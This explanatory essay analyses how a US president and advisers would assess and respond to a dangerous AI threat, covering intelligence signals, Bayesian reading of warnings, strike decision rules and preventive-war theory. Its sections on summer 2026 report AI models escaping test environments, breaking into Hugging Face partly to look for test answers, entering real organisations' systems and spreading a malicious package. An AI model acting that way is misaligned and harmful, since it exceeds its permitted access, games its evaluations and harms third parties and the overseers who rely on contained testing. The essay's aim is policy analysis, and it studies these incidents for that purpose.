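# How a president would decide in the first days of an AI threat: advisers, uncertainty and panic

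## The threat, the decision and the people who make it

If a dangerous AI system threatened the United States, the president would choose the response on the advice of perhaps a dozen officials, probably before any of them could confirm the system's abilities. No government has yet faced a confirmed superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but officials have rehearsed the situation, and one rehearsal gives a fair idea of how a first warning might look.

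*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes a scenario in which the White House receives reports of a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence analysts see similar attacks in other countries and do not know who is behind them. Some officials want military options against the states they suspect, while others want to start switching off digital systems at home. A week later, the officials learn that no state is directing the attack. It comes from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that are spreading through networks worldwide, and nobody knows their goals.

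### AGI, superintelligence and runaway AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, but definitions differ on which tasks count. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort the definitions by the work AI must match: AI research alone, all scientific work except handling the equipment, all cognitive work in the economy, or all work, including physical work. They think AI may well pass these milestones in roughly that order, in which case experts could disagree for years about whether the same system was AGI. The choice of definition changes the advice a president gets. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to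 be.

"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in Washington it has acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That December, the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and signals intelligence, and two federal cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement that used "SI" for models US companies had already built. Some agencies kept writing "AI", as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. If a briefing said "the rival has deployed SI",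 someone would therefore have to ask whether that meant an ordinary chatbot or something unprecedented.

Runaway AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person, company or state. RAND tends to call this "rogue" AI. A milder, related problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Those models still had a known owner who could answer questions. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

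### Three forms of the threat

*A rival is close to superintelligence.* RAND's Two Moonshots scenario begins near this point, with US intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. So far the Party has only made the decision and spent some money. The danger depends on forecasts that the programme will work, that it will work on schedule, and that whoever gets there first will keep the lead. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right. The president has time to act but little proof that action is necessary.

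*A rival already has it.* Negele and colleagues give two reasons for alarm. Automated research could yield new weapons faster than an opponent could adapt, and the weaker state would have no credible guarantee that the stronger one would respect its interests. They also point out that few weapons have abruptly overturned a military balance. The president now has to judge what the rival's system can do today and whether the rival means to use it, rather than forecast its development. A strike is also riskier, because the rival may be able to retaliate with the system the strike was meant to destroy.

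*An AI of unknown origin is attacking.* In this case the president knows that the attack is doing harm but not who is behind it. RAND's players saw that the best responses to China, to terrorists and to a runaway AI would rule each other out. For example, a government can hardly mobilise against Beijing in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help lock down the world's networks.

These situations can overlap. An unexplained attack might be the first sign that a rival already has the system that analysts thought was a year away.

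The surprise could also come from an American laboratory. The leading ones hold stronger models than they release, so their public products are a poor guide to what they have developed, and outsiders learn about the unreleased models when the companies choose to disclose them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two of these laboratories, said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three months earlier OpenAI had said that its Astra model reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as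 Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Two Moonshots takes up the same possibility in its second half. While officials are still arguing about China, a leading US company reports that it has crossed a performance threshold, which it calls AGI, and asks for government support. The president then has to judge a claim from a firm with an obvious interest in being believed. The two companies also wrote in their December statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", which suggests that a discovery reported to the White House from San Francisco may already exist elsewhere.

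### What makes it a crisis

In the 1960s, the political scientist Charles Hermann gave the standard definition of a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people deciding, leaves them little time to respond, and takes them by surprise. Hermann judged whether time was short by when the decision itself would change, because an option closes or the problem becomes a different one. Even a year's warning of a rival's superintelligence may be short if hardening power grids and military networks takes three years.

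It is doubtful that an AI emergency would come as a surprise, since people have been predicting one for years. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take, and had to scramble. On that view, officials can expect an emergency in general and still be surprised when it happens. Michael Brecher, another scholar of crises, replaced surprise in the definition of a crisis with the likelihood of military hostilities.

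Hermann used the term "reflexive" for a situation that is grave and urgent but that the decision-makers anticipated. He expected them to respond with a plan they already had. Whether an AI threat becomes a crisis in the full sense therefore depends partly on how well the government has prepared, and RAND's players thought the United States had not prepared.

### Preemptive and preventive strikes

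A first strike is an attack, by cyber or military means, made before the other side has attacked. It is preemptive if the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventive if the aim is to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to war. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was not yet operating, was preventive. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

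Whether a state may lawfully strike first depends on whether an attack is imminent. The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers read into this an older right to act just before an attack. They trace it to US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer accept a right to attack a capability because somebody might use it one day. The administration of George W. Bush argued in 2002 that the definition of imminence had to be broadened to cover enemies who hide their weapons. A high-level UN panel replied in 2004 that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

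Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a strike on a rival's unfinished project would be preventive on almost any reading. If the rival already has the system, the legal case for a strike depends on evidence that the rival intends to use it. The victim of an attack of unknown origin may defend itself, but only against the attacker, and retaliating against the wrong country would be a first strike on that country.

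Webster's test is hard to apply to a very fast attack. If a superintelligence could disable a country's defences within minutes, a president who waited for the last moment to act might miss it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts favoured asking whether the victim was about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. This test is looser, but it still requires an opponent who has decided to attack, and a large data centre doesn't prove that. Advisers who want a strike will nonetheless have a reason to call the threat imminent, and a president should probably ask what they mean by it. Quiet sabotage is harder still to judge, because states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect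 rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies heavily on such operations.

### Who advises and who decides

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president, who chairs it. Its members by law include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy. Much of the argument takes place in a lower-level group, the Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials prepare a recommendation without the president present. The national security advisor usually chairs it. RAND's players act as members of this committee.

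The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's most senior military officer and, by law, the principal military adviser to the president, the secretary of defense and the Council. The Chairman commands no troops. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the combatant commanders, including the head of US Cyber Command, and the Chairman at most passes them along. The Chairman therefore explains strike options to the president but is outside the chain of command that would carry them out.

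The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies and tells the president what they believe and how sure they are. Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also helped lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he would head it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) names Clayton as its chair. The force's work includes consulting AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton therefore has both knowledge of foreign programmes and contact with domestic ones. His second role is in tension with the custom that intelligence chiefs describe threats and leave policy to others.

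The science adviser, who normally directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is not a statutory member of the Council and can attend its meetings only if the president's rules allow it or someone invites them. That is a weak position for the official closest to the question of what the AI system can do, which everyone else needs answered.

None of these people can give the order. The Council cannot bind the president by vote, and as commander in chief the president needs no adviser's consent to launch a strike. The president can overrule even a unanimous committee, or bypass it and telephone a company's chief executive. Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but by then the president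 would already have made the decisions of the first days.

In Britain the prime minister chairs a National Security Council of ministers, takes assessments from the Joint Intelligence Committee and manages emergencies through crisis meetings known as COBR. The expectation that the cabinet will share responsibility is stronger than in Washington. In China the Politburo Standing Committee, the Central National Security Commission and the Central Military Commission handle the same work, and Xi Jinping leads all three.

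### What kind of evidence exists

Rehearsals come closest to the event. RAND has run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. A further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus, and RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions in which senior officials played cabinet ministers. Such games show what experienced people ask for and where they disagree, but they are a much weaker guide to what a president would do. A typical session lasts two hours, and everybody knows that no lives are at stake. Only seven of the 50 players in the four runs of the Los Angeles scenario were current or former principals. The players also sit as the committee, so they recommend a course of action but never have to give the order.

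Past decisions about unknown weapons, such as those over Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2003, had real stakes and left extensive records that can show how leaders reasoned about arsenals they could not fully see. However, there are few such cases, and historians remember them because they were dramatic. Missiles also could not copy themselves to another country overnight, as an AI might.

Unlike historians, political scientists and psychologists can run experiments that vary one thing at a time. They can give half their subjects a deadline or a frightening briefing, then compare their choices with those of the other half. But the subjects are often students or members of the public, and no laboratory can reproduce the responsibility of giving an order that might start a war.

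Finally, the US government's handling of powerful AI models in 2026 is the best evidence on who takes part in decisions and how the agencies and companies deal with each other, and it involved real officials, systems and money at risk. In the December cryptography case, the companies came forward themselves, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and nobody had to decide whether to attack another country.

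## What a government could find out in the first hours

A president would first want to know what the AI system can do and who is behind it. Verification means establishing what a system can really do, not just what people claim or fear, and attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. If a rival state is building the system, the president already knows who owns it but still needs verification. After an attack of unknown origin, the president needs both, and investigators may well establish one long before the other.

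### Six kinds of signal

Chip purchases and electricity use are the signals a government is most likely to have on file before the crisis. Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a government can use sales and customs records to estimate roughly the largest model a rival could train, and how soon. Electricity demand shows whether the chips are running. A steady load that lasts for weeks suggests training, since demand from people using a finished model tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Neither signal shows whether the training worked. Smuggled chips don't appear in the records, and better methods can produce a stronger model with the same chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one despite American export controls, and analysts argued for months over how many chips the company had used.

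A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Images show the buildings, the substations and the rows of cooling units, so analysts can estimate how much power the site could draw. If they also have last month's images, they can spot a new fence or air-defence battery within hours. But they can't see what the computers are doing. A building that is training a dangerous model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions with an older model. A rival could also divide the work among several ordinary-looking sites, or build a half-empty hall as a decoy.

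Spies and intercepted messages are the best sources on what the rival intends. An intercepted order to use the system, for example, would be direct evidence on whether an attack is imminent. But insiders can be sincere and wrong. Before the 2003 war, some of Saddam Hussein's own senior officers believed that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons, so a spy who recruited one of them would have sent home a false report in good faith. Similarly, the director of an AI laboratory who has promised superintelligence by the spring has a strong incentive to report progress, and the country's leaders may then repeat the claim in phone calls that the other side intercepts. Recruiting a better source takes months, which is too long to help in the first hours.

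At home, the quickest step is to call the companies. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of firms, and that the private sector owns almost 94 per cent of the computing power in the United States. The government relies largely on what these firms volunteer, and the authors expect them to volunteer less as the disadvantages of openness grow. A company knows things about its model that no agency could learn in a day, but it may exaggerate to win government support, play down a fault to avoid regulation, or not know what its model has been doing.

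Test results are more direct evidence, if the testers have the model. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But no rival will hand over its best model for such a test. Scores can also be too low, if the testers never found the right instructions or tools, or too high, if the model got hold of the answers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to a hacking test called ExploitGym, Fortune (2026) reported.

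Finally, a government can look at the damage, which shows the least an attacker can do. If somebody or something has opened the valves at a water plant, the attacker is able to do that, whatever experts had forecast. The attacker may be holding back much more, or may have used everything it had. The damage is also a poor guide to motive, because a stolen password looks much the same whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or a badly contained experiment took it.

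### Why missiles can be counted

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could check many of each other's claims from orbit. In 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites helped cut the estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, when earlier forecasts had run into the hundreds. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a very large vehicle, and its flight tests show up on radar. But satellites couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads that type had carried in tests.

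It is hard to think of a similar rule for AI. Hardware limits what a developer can train, but the result also depends on the data, the algorithms, and the further training and tools added afterwards. A data centre can hold a mediocre model one day and a far better one a few days later, with no change to the building or its electricity use. The finished model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Satellites couldn't detect someone copying it, and bombing the data centre would leave copies stored elsewhere intact.

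Inspectors would help less with AI than they do with missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. If a government turned inspectors away, other countries couldn't tell from the refusal whether it was hiding a weapon or protecting its companies.

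### The ambiguous period before AGI

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, Robert Jervis's account of how a state that tries to protect itself can make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack assumes the worst and builds up its own. The rival does the same, and each fears that its opponent will be stronger if it waits. Striking early can then look rational even if neither side wants a war.

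Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because the important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't assess. Companies do much of the work on their own timetables, so a firm's commercial decision could look like a government's military one. She compares the situation to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster move to AGI that rivals could watch might be safer than a slow one. AGI might even calm a crisis by forecasting how the other side would read a blockade or a threat.

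Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, takes the opposite view in the next chapter. He argues that the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences will grow as armed forces adopt the technology. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A faster race would leave that state less time to check whether it was right.

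Kreps seems right about the source of the danger but less convincing about the remedy. Her argument assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can see things like test results and how much computing power is in use. She concedes that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival stays closed. Without that transparency, speed only leaves less time for checking. The ambiguity might also continue after AGI arrives, if experts still disagree about whether the system counts as AGI. Kreps placed full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If Brundage is closer to being right, governments have very little time left to agree on what they will show each other.

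### What one warning is worth

If a warning arrives anyway, how seriously to take it depends on how likely the threat was beforehand and how often such warnings are wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI threat.

Let the chance of a real threat be 2 per cent before any warning. The warning fires in 80 per cent of the cases where the threat is real and in 10 per cent of the cases where it is not. Out of 10,000 such situations, 200 involve a real threat and 9,800 do not. The warning fires in 160 of the real cases and in 980 of the others, so only 160 of the 1,140 warnings are correct:

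P(threat | warning) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14 per cent

An adviser could truthfully tell the president that the system catches 80 per cent of real threats. The president might take this to mean there is an 80 per cent chance of a threat, when the actual chance is 14 per cent. That is still seven times the starting figure, and high enough to justify waking people up.

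If a second warning comes from an independent source with the same error rates, it appears in 128 of the 160 real cases and 98 of the 980 false ones. The probability that the threat is real is then 128 in 226, or about 57 per cent. But a second warning from the same source as the first appears in all 1,140 cases, so the probability stays at 14 per cent.

Reports from one source can easily look like reports from several. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, was the source for nearly 100 US intelligence reports, many of them about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He later admitted that he had made the laboratories up. Two agencies that have read the same intercept should count as one warning, and so should two sensors with the same software fault. Two sources that overlap only in part should count for more than one warning but less than two.

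The starting figure matters just as much. If it is 10 per cent instead of 2, a single warning raises the probability to 47 per cent. If it is 0.2 per cent, the same warning leaves it below 2 per cent. Two advisers could therefore agree about a sensor's reliability and still disagree about whether the country is in danger, because only one of them thought superintelligence was near. It would help the president to ask both what figure they started from.

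### Three nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed it too. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him on board. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers and appeared on the screens at all three command posts.

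On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. Engineers took longer to find the cause. After the fault came back on 6 June, they traced it to a failing chip in a communications device.

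One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that somebody woke the national security advisor, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning to say that 220 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned from a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates attributed the alarm to the exercise data of 1979, though the time of the call fits the June 1980 alarm better.

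Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. His colleagues could not see a missile in the satellite's images. He distrusted the system, and he doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he knew he had been right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors. All five reports came from the same system, so the last four added much less evidence of an attack than they seemed to.

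In each case the staff could check the alarm against a different kind of sensor, or wait for one to provide data. They also knew that any real warheads would land within about half an hour. With an alarm about a rival's superintelligence, there is no comparable sensor to show that the system doesn't exist, and no deadline after which officials could conclude that the alarm was false. An alarm about an attack on power or water plants is closer to the nuclear cases, because engineers can inspect the equipment.

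### Who explained the break-ins of summer 2026

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish. The company used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The company learned how the intruder got in and which passwords it took, but not which model powered the attack or who was running it. It reported the case to law enforcement.

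OpenAI identified the attacker as its own models, which had escaped from a sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. At first, Hugging Face described a malicious dataset as the route in, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's later report also included a malicious dataset.

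Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the compromise, even though the victim cooperated and the AI's owner was willing to confess. For five of those days, the public knew only that an AI of unknown origin had broken into a major technology company. That is a mild version of RAND's Los Angeles scenario, and someone who suspected a Chinese operation could have found support for that theory in the same logs. The intruder's behavior did offer a clue to its motive. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf observed that it was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of anything a human thief could sell.

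In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If an official had telephoned the company on 16 July to ask whether the attack came from OpenAI, it might still have said no in good faith.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. The two victims Anthropic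 could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In one of the three incidents, the model published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The model had not chosen the company as a target, so an investigator who inferred the attacker's aims from the victim's identity would have been misled.

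The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Other organisations had similar trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

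In the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases, the explanation came from whoever had been running the model and had kept a record of what it did. An obvious early step for a president is therefore to have every leading American laboratory search its records. Anthropic's review suggests that a first answer could come within a day or so. If a laboratory reported that its model was responsible, that would answer many of the president's questions. Reports that nothing had been found would be weaker evidence, given the incident that Anthropic missed, and a hostile government or a criminal group would have no reason to answer honestly.

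### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The public could not easily verify the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography, because the findings were secret and had to be judged from official statements.

The first statements were confusing. On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Caputo and colleagues reported that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Two days later, in a notice reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and called the threat "significant". The agency did not say which systems. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could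 not share the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used kinds of encryption. Outsiders could not tell whether the Monday and Wednesday announcements concerned the same discovery.

On Thursday Britain's NCSC confirmed that they did not. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the second discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms, which were already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name them. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin does not report whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves or accepted the American assessment. If they checked it, the British statement counts as a second, largely independent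 warning in the sense of the Bayes example; otherwise it only repeats the NSA's warning.

Few AI threats would be easier to verify than a mathematical discovery. An agency with the details of a complete attack can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. If the discovery only makes an attack somewhat faster, specialists have to check the proof and confirm that it proves the right statement. The discoverers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also helped the government by consulting it closely about what to disclose and when. A president worried about a rival's AI would have no such help. Even a confirmed discovery is only weak evidence about whether the same model could disable an air-defence network.

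The NSA and the NCSC agreed about the finding but not about how quickly to act. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to the newer encryption. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems to make the move.

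## When striking first would and would not pay

The NSA and the NCSC showed that officials can agree about a threat and still disagree about what to do. A president considering a strike has to judge how likely the threat is, whether the strike would work, how much harm it would prevent and how much harm it would cause.

### The simplest rule

Strike only if

p × s × D > C

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, s is the probability that the strike works, D is the loss that a successful strike averts, and C is the loss the attacker suffers from striking, including any retaliation. The attacker suffers C even if the threat is not real, so p does not multiply it.

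Let D be 100, C be 20 and s be 0.5, which are illustrative numbers like those in the Bayes example. Striking first is worthwhile only if p is above 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40 per cent. After a single warning p was 14 per cent, so the strike would prevent an expected loss of 7, less than C. After a second, independent warning p was 57 per cent, so it would prevent an expected loss of 28.5, more than C. The decision to go to war could therefore depend on whether two agencies really had separate sources.

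The threshold is just as sensitive to s, the chance that the strike works. If s is only 25 per cent, p, the probability that the threat is real, must exceed 80 per cent. If s is below 20 per cent, the strike isn't worthwhile even when the threat is certain. An adviser arguing for an attack therefore has to show that the strike is likely enough to work, as well as that the danger is real.

### What waiting is worth

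The rule compares striking now with doing nothing, but a president can also wait and strike later. Suppose that a delay would reveal whether the threat is real, and that the president would then attack only if it was. Call the later strike's chance of success s₂. Waiting is worth

p × (s₂ × D − C)

If p is 57 per cent, an immediate strike has an expected gain of 28.5 − 20 = 8.5. If a later strike is just as likely to work, waiting has an expected gain of 0.57 × (50 − 20) = 17.1, about twice as much, because the president doesn't lose 20 on an attack in the 43 per cent of cases where there is nothing to attack. Waiting is still better as long as the later strike has more than about a 35 per cent chance of success. If p is 90 per cent, the president has less to learn by waiting, and waiting is better only if the later strike has more than about a 48 per cent chance of success.

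This is the most favourable case for delay. No sensor can rule out a superintelligence, so officials may be as uncertain after a week as they were before. The rival might also attack or move its system in the meantime, and s₂ has to include that risk. Still, the calculation gives a president two questions for anyone who says it is now or never: what would the government learn in a few days, and how far would the odds of success fall by then?

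### When the loss has no limit

Some advisers will object that 100 is far too low for D, and may say that no number is high enough if a rival's superintelligence could end the country or humanity. With s and C unchanged, a D of 10,000 lowers the threshold from 40 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and a D of one million lowers it to 0.004 per cent. If D is unlimited, a strike is worthwhile at any p above zero. A president who accepted this would have to bomb one country after another on the basis of rumours.

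But the strike itself could start a nuclear war, and the same reasoning applies to that. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that such a war would be as bad as the loss the strike is meant to avert. If both losses are so large that the other costs hardly matter, the rule becomes

p × s > r

At 14 per cent, with s at 0.5, striking is worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a nuclear war is below 7 per cent. At 57 per cent, the limit is about 28 per cent. The size of the catastrophe no longer affects the decision, so the president has to judge whether the strike prevents more risk of catastrophe than it creates. If both losses are infinite, both sides of the original rule are infinite too, and it gives no answer. If an adviser treats superintelligence as an infinite loss and nuclear war as a very large but finite one, the rule will favour striking however likely the strike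 is to start a nuclear war.

Nobody can estimate r with much confidence. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. Neither the person standing on it nor the onlookers know exactly how likely a slip is. A limited attack is like taking a few steps down that slope. Both governments may want to keep the fighting small and still fail, because of a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an officer who exceeds orders.

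There are also reasons to doubt that D is unlimited. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, at a cost that compared well with other methods. RAND similarly distinguishes a lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance from a temporary head start. The loss from a temporary head start is finite, though it may be serious.

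### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and has an incentive to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rival cannot credibly promise not to use greater power once it has it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over strategically important territory can all result from a large, rapid shift in power.

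In a simplified example, two states share wealth worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the wealth and give the rest to the winner for good. War is therefore worth 40 a year to each state, and both would do better by splitting the wealth evenly. But next year a new weapon will raise one state's chance of winning to 90 per cent. War will then be worth 72 a year to that state, which will accept nothing less, so the other can get at most 28.

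Over 11 years, the declining state can expect 440 if it fights now. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 380: 100 this year, if the rival hands over everything, and 28 in each of the next ten years. So it fights. An even split every year would have given each side 550. The rival would gladly promise that split today, but from the second year nothing would force it to keep its word. If the weapon raised the rival's chances only to 60 per cent, the two could still reach a deal.

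*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state finishes building it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure China by instructing its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build another AI without that safeguard. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to restrict itself that much. China would also have to trust that the published instructions were the real ones. However, a dominant United States might decide that subduing China wasn't worth the expense or the remaining risk to American cities.

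Better intelligence can make war more likely. Powell notes that in the late 1930s Britain was unsure what would satisfy Hitler and made concessions to him. It went to war after becoming more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. If a president confirmed that a rival was months from superintelligence and meant to use it for conquest, p would rise and the case for a strike would get stronger.

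Powell also describes how a state may attack without any shift in power, because deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Officials who had just seen what it would cost to protect every power grid and military network might find that tempting, but the comparison holds only if the attack removes the threat. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the theory of preventive war for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is completely destroyed. If a rival can rebuild its data centres, the attacker still faces the same shift in power, and the rival has a new reason for revenge.

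### When nobody can see the other side arming

The example above takes the new weapon's arrival as given, but a government chooses whether to build one, and it may decide not to if it expects an attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a model of this choice in 2014. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, introduces their work.

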